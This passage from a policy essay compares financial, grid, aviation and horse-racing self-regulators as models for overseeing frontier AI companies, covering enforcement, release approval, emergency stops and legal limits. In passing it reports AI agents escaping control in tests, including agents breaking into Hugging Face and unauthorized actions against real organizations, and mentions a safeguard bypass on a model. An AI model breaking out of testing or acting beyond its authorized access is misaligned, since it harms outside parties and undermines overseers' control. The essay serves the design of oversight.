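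Thomas expects members of an AI body to favor enforcement because each will want its rivals scrutinized. The NASD's dealers did want scrutiny of their rivals, by which they meant outsiders with few seats on the committees, but they had much less interest in exposing a practice from which they all profited. AI companies could behave the same way if, for example, they were all cutting the same test short.

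The NASD already had the legal power to act, so its failure lay in who controlled it. The SEC censured it and required changes. Industry committees lost their veto over cases, people from outside the industry gained a majority on the board, and the NASD promised to spend an extra $100 million over five years, much of it on surveillance. The SEC found no explicit agreement among the dealers, but they paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

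The SEC supervised the NASD throughout, but two professors found the pattern first because anyone could study dealers' prices. An AI industry body should therefore publish enough about its members' test results and its own cases for outsiders to notice patterns.

### How everyone missed Madoff

Bernard Madoff owned a brokerage firm and also claimed to invest money for clients. By the time he was arrested in December 2008, clients' account statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist. FINRA or the NASD had examined the brokerage at least every other year for 20 years, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. But the fraud was in the investment business, and the law puts investment advisers under the SEC, not FINRA.

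In *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program*, Bowsher, Brown and colleagues (2009) reviewed what had gone wrong in two large frauds. They wanted FINRA to have wider jurisdiction and to stop relying almost entirely on data from the firms it examined, Investment Executive reported.

The government did no better, although it had jurisdiction and could issue subpoenas. The SEC had received "more than ample information" about Madoff in complaints, according to the summary in beSpacific's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*. The SEC's inspector general found no sign that personal ties to Madoff had influenced the examiners. A companion SEC review (2009) found that the examiners had never checked his claimed trades against an independent source, which would probably have exposed him.

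Coercive power helps only if investigators think to use it. In AI, the equivalent of an independent trading record would be a cloud provider's log of how much computing a developer had used. An industry body could demand that log only if the provider were a member or a law required the provider to cooperate. Google runs its own data centers, so an investigator looking into Google would have to inspect the machines or find another source, such as records of chip purchases.

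### Repeat offenders and unpaid awards

Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru tested how well discipline works in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019). They used FINRA's public records on everyone registered with it between 2005 and 2015, about 1.2 million people. About 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, meaning a customer settlement, a regulatory penalty, a dismissal for cause or something similar. At some of the largest firms, the share was above 15 percent.

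About a third of the advisers with a misconduct record had offended more than once, and past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend. About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of those found another in the industry within a year, often at a firm where misconduct was already common. Some may have done nothing wrong, because firms sometimes settle a complaint to avoid the cost of fighting it. Still, FINRA let most of these people keep working, although three economists could predict from the records it held who was likely to offend.

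FINRA also has trouble getting money to victims. It runs the arbitration system that settles most disputes between investors and brokers, and it can suspend a broker who doesn't pay an award, but the threat of suspension has no effect on a firm that has already closed. GAO estimated in 2000 that investors had not received 80 percent of the money arbitrators awarded them in 1998. A group of investors' lawyers later counted $62 million in unpaid awards from 2013, nearly a quarter of that year's total. Since 2022 FINRA has been able to make firms with unusually bad records set money aside in advance.

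A catastrophe could leave a frontier AI company owing more in damages than everything it owned. The threat of expulsion from an industry body would then have no effect, so a regulator should require insurance or a deposit while the company still has money.

### Penalties for companies that must keep running

NERC, the power grid's SRO, can't use expulsion as FINRA does, because cutting off a large utility would leave its customers without power. It relies on fines and repair plans instead. A regional body under NERC investigates a violation and proposes a penalty, which can exceed $1.5 million per violation per day. NERC then files the penalty with FERC, the agency that supervises it. The penalty takes effect after 30 days unless FERC reviews it, on its own initiative or because the company objects. FERC can confirm, change or cancel the penalty, but it usually lets it stand.

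FERC sees NERC's cases more closely than the SEC sees FINRA's, most of which end in settlements that nobody appeals. FERC can also investigate a company directly. After a large blackout in Florida in 2008, it worked with NERC on a settlement in which Florida Power & Light paid $25 million. Companies that report and fix minor violations usually pay nothing, which encourages them to report violations.

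The weakness of the arrangement is that the fines are small. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of its security standards. Together, the violations posed a serious risk to the grid. NERC withheld the company's name, but news reports identified it as Duke Energy. The penalty was about 0.04 percent of Duke's annual revenue of about $25 billion.

### Expelling one of six

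Expulsion from a voluntary AI body would do a company very little harm. If SAFA, the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, expelled Google, Google could keep selling its models and would no longer have to follow SAFA's rules. SAFA would lose one of its three sponsors. Google might be embarrassed, but it could blame its competitors for the dispute.

A statute like the one behind FINRA would make expulsion a severe penalty, perhaps too severe for anyone to use. FINRA can expel a small brokerage because thousands of others can serve its customers. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, and expelling a leading one would cut off millions of users and remove a large part of the industry's competition. A company that knows this can assume the body won't carry out the threat.

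The body therefore needs penalties that it could actually impose on its largest member:

- A ban on one model is more believable than a ban on the whole company. The export controls of June 2026 led Anthropic to disable two models for a time, and the company survived.
- A fine should rise with revenue and exceed what the company gained by breaking the rule.
- Extra tests or an outside monitor, at the company's expense, would suit a repeat offender.
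- A bar on individuals would let the company carry on without the people responsible.

FINRA's record of 1,289 barred people and 20 expelled firms suggests that barring individuals is the most practical of these penalties. Thomas proposes that the safety officers who sign off on tests could need a license from the SRO, which they could then lose. But a safety officer may be the person who objected to a release. The executives who approve releases should need a license too, or the company could let a junior employee take the blame each time.

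Having few members also makes it hard for an industry body to judge violations fairly. FINRA can find panelists from brokerages that don't compete with the accused firm. In frontier AI, anyone from another member company works for a direct rival, which would gain customers if the accused company had to withdraw a model. Industry employees could advise a panel on technical questions, but they should not vote on its decisions.

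SAFA could gain some leverage over its members without a statute. Each member could deposit, say, $100 million with a bank and let an independent panel deduct fines from it, if antitrust law allowed this. A member could still resign, but it would not get the fines back.

### Companies outside the body

An industry body has the least power over people who never joined it. In 2025 FINRA found more than 550 websites whose owners were impersonating its member firms or their brokers, but it can't expel impostors because they aren't members. FINRA also referred 1,729 cases of possible fraud, insider trading or other misconduct to the SEC, other regulators and law enforcement.

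The law can solve this for American AI companies by making membership compulsory. Thomas would also let the supervising agency designate a company that organizes itself to stay just under the threshold.

Foreign developers are harder to control. Thomas would make them follow the SRO's rules without giving them a vote, since Congress would never let a Chinese company help write American rules or see secret tests. American cloud companies and resellers could not offer a foreign model unless the SRO had certified the version sold in the United States. This puts the legal duty on companies that American courts can reach. The rule would restrict businesses more effectively than individuals, who can get around a block, but Thomas notes that businesses account for most of the use.

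A country can use access to its market to get foreign records opened for inspection, as the United States did in accounting. By December 2020, China had kept the PCAOB's inspectors out for more than a decade. That month, Congress passed a law that would ban American trading in a company's shares if its auditor went three years without inspection. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and by December the board reported full access.

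Open models have no single seller who could lose a license. Thomas would have the supervising agency test them at public expense and keep a register of those that pass. A company could offer only registered models to the public and would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not weakened their safeguards. This seems workable for a cloud company with thousands of customers, but it would do nothing about someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer. Only the police could pursue that person, and usually only after harm had occurred. For the most dangerous capabilities, the time to intervene is before the developer publishes the model.

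### What has happened to AI companies

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models and protecting them from theft. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored the companies' public conduct against these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

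The scores measure what companies had disclosed, and companies have reasons not to describe their security, so a company that kept good security secret would have scored badly. Even so, outsiders could not tell the careful companies from the careless ones, and no company faced a penalty. OpenAI scored high, but its agents still broke into Hugging Face a year later.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Early in 2026 it publicly withdrew the promise, explaining in a statement that Thomas quotes that it didn't think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Thomas accepts that competition left Anthropic no choice. Withdrawing the promise publicly was at least more honest than quietly breaking it. But the Frontier Model Forum had no power to hold Anthropic to the promise or to make its other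 members adopt it.

Public authorities have begun to act under general laws. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its business practices and give up profits from those practices.

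The case shows how hard it can be to get evidence even with legal powers. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. It allegedly answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A voluntary body would have had no way to compel more, but the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce the rest.

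OpenAI replies that it has published detailed reports, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. It also says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. That complaint has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar escapes, but it is a reason to investigate the other labs too.

The penalties are hard to predict because Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, and the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of the 80 incidents once, OpenAI would owe $200,000, a negligible sum for the company. If it counted each misleading statement to the public, the total could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, counting each deceptive communication about surgical implants as a separate violation.

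Florida sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of releasing a product that it knew could harm consumers. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and Axios later reported that the commission was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

Consumer law can give voluntary promises some force, because a company that falsely says it is keeping one may be deceiving its customers. But this rewards companies that promise little, since a company that never signs a pledge, or withdraws it before breaking it, has not lied. Judges applying these laws also have no agreed standard for deciding what counts as a reasonable safeguard.

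### Who should hold each power

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that private bodies can write standards, test models and audit companies, but that any decision to compel disclosure, punish a company or exclude it from the market should be made by a federal agency or wait for its prompt review. It warns that a body that did all of this would come under ever closer government control. The SEC was originally meant to hold its power in reserve, keeping "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", as one of its early chairmen put it, but Congress greatly expanded its role in 1975 after self-regulation fell short.

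Cato is right about exclusion but too strict about evidence. If an SRO had to ask an agency before demanding each document, it would be slow, and a company could use the delay to alter or delete records. FINRA's staff can demand records directly, and an AI body's staff should be able to do the same with its members. The agency should subpoena the evidence when a member refuses to provide it or when an outsider, such as a cloud provider or a former employee, has it.

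An SRO's panel can make the first judgment if the companies have no votes on it and no veto over which cases the staff bring. It can also impose moderate fines and order extra tests, with a right of appeal to the agency. It should file every penalty with the agency, as NERC does, so that officials can spot settlements that are too lenient. The agency should have to approve large fines, bars on executives and the suspension of a model before they take effect, except in an emergency, when it should be able to act at once. Only the agency should be able to exclude a company, because this could deprive millions of people of a service.

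The agency also needs its own investigators, who can open a case without waiting for the SRO. The NASD pursued its largest members only when it knew the SEC was watching, and the SEC started watching closely only after two professors had done the investigating. A small team that regularly reinvestigated a few of the SRO's closed cases would keep it honest more reliably.

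## Approving or stopping a release

Approving a release means deciding whether the public may use a model at all. This decision comes before fines and bans, which follow a broken rule. Testers can measure, for example, how much a model helps a novice grow a virus, but whoever approves the model accepts the remaining risk on the public's behalf, including risks that nobody tested for.

Approving or stopping a release needs a public decision-maker because the thresholds for frontier AI will have gaps for years, and the approver will have to use judgment. Two tests may give conflicting results, or a model may pass them all and still behave strangely. The approver can also choose an option between approval and refusal, such as releasing the model to a few security firms first. These choices, like the choice of thresholds, determine how much risk the public faces. A private body could approve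 releases if the law fixed a threshold for every danger, because approval would then be almost clerical.

Ordering an emergency stop is different from approving a release. An approver has weeks to decide, and the product stays off the market in the meantime. Someone ordering a stop may have to decide within an hour, on poor evidence, while millions of people are using the product.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

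A new airliner design needs a certificate from the FAA, the aviation regulator. The agency has never had enough engineers to check every part, and since 1950 Congress has let it delegate some of the work to private people, including manufacturers' employees. By 2004, according to GAO, such people were doing more than 90 percent of the certification work. For a Boeing aircraft, the process went roughly like this:

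1. Boeing wrote plans for proving that each system met the FAA's rules.
2. The FAA decided which plans to handle itself and which to delegate.
3. For a delegated plan, a Boeing engineer with authority to act for the FAA checked the evidence and signed.
4. The FAA certified the whole design.

The FAA kept the final decision on whether to certify the 737 MAX. But by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing, so much of what it knew about the aircraft came only from the company.

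The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a pilot's command. It relied on one sensor at a time, and a false reading could trigger it repeatedly. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people.

The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX crashes published a 2016 Boeing survey. Of the responding engineers who acted for the FAA, 39 percent said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The FAA used to choose and supervise such engineers directly, but under a program Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose them and they reported to its managers.

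The FAA also lacked important facts. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a response time of about four seconds. Some engineers acting for the FAA knew about the simulator result, but the agency didn't hear of it. Boeing later made the software much more powerful. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of this change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. In 2021, to settle a criminal charge, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

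The House committee also blamed the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight." About 45 FAA employees supervised a Boeing unit of about 1,500.

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020:

- The FAA must approve each engineer whom a manufacturer chooses to act for it, and must give these engineers advisers inside the agency whom they can contact directly.
- A manager who interferes with their work can face a civil penalty.
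- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including systems that act without a pilot's command.
- Before delegating work on a critical design feature, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react.

These changes address the right problems, though the engineers still depend on Boeing for their careers. In 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against the engineers, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings.

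### What the safe record shows

Defenders of delegation can cite a good safety record. No passenger died in an accident on a major American airline between February 2009 and April 2018, when private engineers did most of the certification work. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's system was effective and should be kept. The FAA's acting head had told the Senate that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

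Aviation's safety record shows that company engineers can safely approve familiar things, such as seats and wiring, because decades of accidents have shown what to test. The record is much weaker evidence about new features that a company would like to play down. In 2013 Boeing employees discussed describing MCAS as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. Pilots, mechanics and accident investigators also deserve much of the credit for the record. A bad approval can look fine for a while. The 737 MAX carried passengers for about 17 months before its first crash.

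Each frontier model is new in the ways that matter most, and AI has no equivalent of aviation's long list of understood failures. A company's own staff might reasonably approve a cheaper version of an approved model, if they had the protections that Congress gave Boeing's engineers. But they should not make the final decision on a model that can do something dangerous that earlier models could not.

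### Private bodies that can stop things

Stock exchanges stop trading when prices fall too fast. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, drops 7 percent below the previous day's close, every US exchange halts for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The exchanges wrote these rules and the SEC approved them. Falls of 7 percent halted trading four times in March 2020. The exchanges and other firms then studied whether the halts had worked and published their findings. The SEC made the rules permanent in 2022.

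Even simple triggers can misfire. On August 24, 2015, a separate rule for individual securities caused nearly 1,300 trading halts, which made it harder to price funds that held the halted shares. In January 2016, China suspended its new market-wide halts within a week of starting them, because investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped.

Halts cause much more anger when they depend on judgment and can't be undone. In December 2022 FINRA stopped trading in MMTLP, an unlisted stock, shortly before the shares were due to be exchanged for stock in a private company. Trading never resumed, so investors who had planned to sell in the last days couldn't. Dozens of members of Congress later demanded an explanation. A written rule allowed FINRA to halt trading because of an "extraordinary event," but nobody outside FINRA could measure whether one had occurred.

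On the power grid, organizations called reliability coordinators, many of them private nonprofits, can order utilities to cut off customers. Their authority comes from NERC standards that FERC has approved. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, the grid's frequency, normally 60 cycles a second, stayed below 59.4 for more than four minutes. Had it stayed there for nine minutes, power plants would have begun disconnecting automatically, and the whole state might have lost power for weeks. The Texas coordinator, ERCOT, ordered cuts that reached 20,000 megawatts.

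The 2003 blackout suggests that waiting would have been worse. Investigators concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time would probably have kept the failure from spreading. They recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they order such cuts.

People more or less accept these powers because a public agency approved the rules beforehand, the trigger is a number that others can check, the action is reversible, and a public review follows. The Texas cuts were only partly reversible. ERCOT could restore the power, but utilities could not rotate the cuts as planned, so many homes went without power for days and people died in the cold.

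Public agencies can also hesitate. After the first MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA warned pilots but let the MAX keep flying. After the second crash, it grounded the aircraft two days later than China did.

### Could a private body stop an AI model?

Much depends on where the model is.

| Condition | Model on the company's servers | Model used only inside the company | Model with downloadable weights |
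|---|---|---|---|
| Rules approved beforehand | Possible | Possible | Possible, for the decision to publish |
| Reversible action | Yes, though customers lose the service meanwhile | Yes, with little harm to outsiders | No, because nobody can recall the copies |
| Measurable trigger | Clear for break-ins by agents, less so for dangerous advice | Similar, but only the company sees the evidence | Test results before publication |
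| Public review afterwards | Possible | Requires access to the company's logs | Possible, but too late to stop the copies |

Stopping a hosted model is the case most like halting trading on a stock market. One reasonable trigger would be an agent entering an outsider's computer without permission, because that either happened or didn't. "The model is too good at biology" would be a much worse trigger, because experts could argue for weeks about whether it had been met.

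The evidence needed to justify a stop also depends on its length. In an invented example, a stop costs a company and its customers $20 million a day and would prevent $10 billion of damage if the danger is real. A three-day stop costs $60 million, so it is worth ordering if the chance of real danger is above 0.6 percent. A 30-day stop costs $600 million, so it is worth ordering only if the chance is above 6 percent. A private duty officer could therefore order a short stop on weak evidence, while a longer one should require more evidence and a public decision. A company deciding alone would wait too long, because it pays for the stop while other people suffer most of the damage.

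Models that only employees use also need a way to be stopped. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of a research test, and OpenAI was running the tests again three days after the agents caused an outage. An automatic rule could have kept the tests paused until someone outside the team had looked at the logs. Government testers face the same danger. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its tests of two models in July 2026.

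Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, Yona reports in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). Making companies build a working off switch is sensible, but the department could order its use only after a catastrophe, which is too late.

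### Voluntary review in 2026

The federal government began with voluntary review. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, told officials to design a system in which developers could give the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered," using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order does not authorize compulsory licensing.

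Thirty days may be too short for the bioweapons trial described earlier, which could take eight weeks, and officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible. Reviewers would have to rely on trials of earlier versions or on the company's own results. The designation test also covers only hacking, so a model that was dangerous only in biology might never qualify.

Officials presented the finished framework to a handful of companies on August 4 and kept it secret. Nolan's sources said it covered closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but neither phrase was clearly defined. It apparently left out models with downloadable weights, even though nobody can recall those once they are released. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*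 which models it covered.

The administration's critics also call the system "de facto licensing." They have a point, because a company that declines a voluntary review knows that the government can restrict its model anyway. In late June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

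In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis also starts with voluntary review up to 30 days before release, but his proposed industry-funded body would do the reviewing. Once its tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body might even coordinate a slowdown among developers. Starting with voluntary review gives testers time to find mistakes in their tests before the tests have legal force. But Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were ready, and members of the body that disliked strict tests would have a reason to keep finding faults in them.

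Amodei wants a federal agency that can block releases from its first day. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls this an FAA for AI. He is right that the agency should have this power immediately, since a dangerous model could appear during the voluntary stage. But the agency will still need outside experts, and the real FAA shows that final approval is a weak check when the company controls what the agency knows.

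### Eighteen days of controls on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected security organizations. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter forbidding access by any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone.

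The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, describing the government's position, said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor, known software flaws. It later tested other models and wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one attack in the report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others can check such a claim, whereas the letter gave no specific reasons for them to check.

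The legal basis was doubtful too. Officials cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether sending a prompt and receiving an answer counts as an export, because the user never sees the model's weights. Commerce sent the letter confidentially, and the public could read it only after Bloomberg published it four days later.

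Commerce let selected organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. The company also promised to cooperate on future releases and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to a letter described by Sobhan.

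The episode shows that the state can act quickly. Anthropic disabled the models within hours, and no voluntary body could have forced it to. But the order met only one of the four conditions that make trading halts acceptable, reversibility. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the letter "standardless" and notes that Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Even if officials acted only out of concern for safety, nobody could rule out that they were motivated by a grudge. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a fair and transparent process.

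An industry body could help by writing better criteria for stopping a release. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating ways around a model's safeguards. It would score how much a method adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack takes and how easily others could find the method. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would have scored low on the first measure. The companies shouldn't choose the score at which a model comes off the market, but a public agency could set it and publish it in advance.

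### Who should say yes and who should say stop

A company should need the supervising agency's approval before it first releases any model with a seriously dangerous new ability, or first uses one widely in-house. Private experts can run most of the tests and recommend a decision. They should report directly to the agency, so that no company manager can filter what officials learn. The agency should have to decide by a fixed deadline and publish its reasons for any refusal, because endless delay would amount to an unexplained ban.

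An industry body's independent staff could have emergency power to suspend a hosted or internal model for up to 72 hours when one of the agency's published triggers occurred. The suspension would end after that unless the agency extended it. Employees of rival developers should have no vote on suspensions, as with rulings on violations. Thomas would leave suspensions after release to the supervising agency. That is right for long suspensions, but an industry body that already monitors the companies could act sooner. The agency should also be able to order a stop itself, in case the industry body protects a member.

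The agency should also decide separately whether a developer may publish a model's weights. It could require the developer to offer a powerful model only from its own servers for the first few months. Researchers and criminals would both look for weaknesses during that time, and the developer could still turn the model off.

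## Legitimacy, accountability and legal limits

An industry body that oversees AI would need people who had no part in choosing it to accept its rules as legitimate, even when they think the rules are mistaken. People who vote for the losing candidate usually obey the winner's laws for a similar reason: they accept how the winner was chosen. The body would also have to withstand legal challenges, since American law limits how much power private parties may hold over one another.

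### Consent and results

People may accept a body's decisions because they had a say in them, directly or through elected representatives, or because the body usually decides well. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called the first input legitimacy and the second output legitimacy. Airline mechanics rely almost entirely on output legitimacy. Passengers don't vote on how to service an engine, and few would want to, because engines rarely fail.

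Suppose AI companies pay twelve excellent scientists to sit on a panel. Without asking anyone else, the panel decides that a model may go on sale if it raises the annual chance of an epidemic that kills 10 million people by no more than 1 in 100,000. That limit allows up to 100 deaths a year on average, and the panel expects the model to save more lives than that by speeding up medical research. Suppose also that the panel is right, and that a fully informed public would have picked the same limit.

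The results are excellent, but the public still has no control. Nobody outside the companies chose the panel, and nobody can dismiss it or make it explain its decisions. If it raises the limit to 1 in 1,000 next year, the public will have no say in that either. People also can't judge the panel by its record, as they can with airline mechanics, because a limit that is far too loose could look fine for decades.

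Where to set the limit on risk also depends on what people value. Two people who agree on every fact may disagree about whether a small chance of 10 million deaths is worse than 100 certain deaths. A cancer patient might accept more risk than a healthy person would in exchange for faster research. Requiring every person's consent would let one person block the model for everyone, so people have to decide through the legislatures they elect.

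The National Electrical Code, which defenders of private standards can cite as a precedent for rules written by unelected engineers, binds builders only where a state or city has adopted it, and voters can replace the officials who did so. A supervising agency can give an AI body's rules the same indirect consent from voters if it meets two conditions. It must be able to replace the panel's number with its own, because an agency that has to approve whatever the experts propose adds very little. Its head must also answer to elected politicians.

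An American agency can't consent to a risk on behalf of people abroad, even though an epidemic, for example, would reach them too. The Council on Foreign Relations expects allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to treat an industry-funded American body as an arbiter of international standards. It also thinks the public would distrust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

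On the *Lawfare Daily* podcast (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), Elham Tabassi, a former AI adviser at the government's standards institute, pointed out that when a certifier announces that a model has passed, the public takes this to mean that the model is safe. A body that certifies AI models should therefore publish what it did not test along with what it did, or it will gain more trust than its tests justify.

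### The coal cases

The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws and the president the power to carry them out. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, courts object when Congress hands either power to private parties.

In 1935 Congress passed a law that made limits on working hours binding on all coal mines once producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal had agreed on them with representatives of more than half the miners. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". The Court objected especially that the law let a majority of producers bind their own competitors. A law that made a safety rule binding whenever most of the big AI developers agreed on it would have the same flaw.

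Congress tried again in 1937. Local boards of coal producers could propose minimum prices, but a government commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). Producers still drafted the prices, but as *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) explains, the boards were now subordinate to the commission, which determined the prices itself.

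The Court took a similar view in 2025, in a case about a private corporation that helps the Federal Communications Commission run a subsidy program. The corporation has to follow the commission's rules, and anyone who objects to one of its decisions can ask the commission to review it afresh.

### The horse-racing authority

The law is less settled when a private body also investigates and punishes people. The main test concerns the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private nonprofit that Congress empowered in 2020 to write and enforce rules on doping and racetrack safety. Congress modeled it on the arrangement for brokers, with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in the SEC's role. Five of the Authority's nine board members come from outside the industry.

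At first the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the law, even one it thought unwise. When people objected to the authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the authority's judgment. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the arrangement in November 2022. Congress quickly gave the FTC the power to cancel, add to or change the authority's rules, much like the SEC's power over FINRA's rules. The Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits have since accepted the authority's rule-writing.

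They disagree about enforcement. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Duncan, 2026) that Congress may not let a private body investigate, issue subpoenas, search property, levy fines and sue people without the FTC's permission. The FTC can review a penalty only after the private body has used its other powers, and may never review the case if the accused person settles.

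Duncan asks readers to imagine a city that lets a private group of car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers. Even though the police could review every fine, anyone would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law. He also describes a real case in which three of the authority's investigators went to a woman's home, questioned her in a small room, and searched her barn and her mother's car. The authority fined her $55,000 and banned her from racing for four years, and she later settled.

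The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025, holding that the FTC stays in charge because it controls the rules on how the authority investigates and can reconsider any penalty from scratch. The Justice Department agrees. In its brief, Sauer and colleagues give the example of a jockey accused of using the whip too often. The authority would watch a video of the race, and the FTC could then watch the same video and decide for itself, so the authority's decision would in practice be only a recommendation.

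That example favors the government because all the evidence is in one video. An investigation of an AI company would be more like the search of the barn. The industry body might spend months demanding internal messages and questioning engineers before it imposed a penalty that an agency could review. The Fifth Circuit's objection therefore applies more strongly to an AI body than to an official who reviews race videos.

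The government and the authority asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. Unless the Court overturns it, a company that wanted to stop an AI body's investigators could try to sue in Texas.

### Expulsion before review

Alpine Securities, the Utah brokerage that charged its customers a $5,000 monthly fee, has fought FINRA in court for years. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered its expulsion. While Alpine was appealing within FINRA, FINRA accused it of still breaking the rules and began a faster proceeding that could have expelled it at once, before the SEC heard Alpine's appeal.

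In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm in this way before the SEC had reviewed the case. A brokerage that has to stop trading loses its customers and staff, so it may no longer exist by the time it wins an appeal. The preliminary ruling let the proceeding continue and did not decide whether FINRA's other powers are constitutional.

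The Supreme Court declined to take the case, according to FindKnowDo's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to FINRA Powers*, and FINRA changed its rules to fit the decision. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that in April 2026 a district judge ruled for FINRA on seven of Alpine's eight claims, finding that it is a private body under sufficient SEC oversight. The eighth claim, that firms facing penalties are entitled to a jury, has to go to an appeals court. Alpine plans to appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

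Blocking the release of a frontier model could do similar damage, because the developer might lose its lead while waiting for an appeal. A 72-hour suspension of a hosted model is easier to defend, since the company would survive it. The Fifth Circuit might still object if a private employee ordered the suspension. An on-call agency official could confirm each suspension within an hour, which would remove most of this risk.

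| Task | Position of a private body that a law has empowered |
|---|---|
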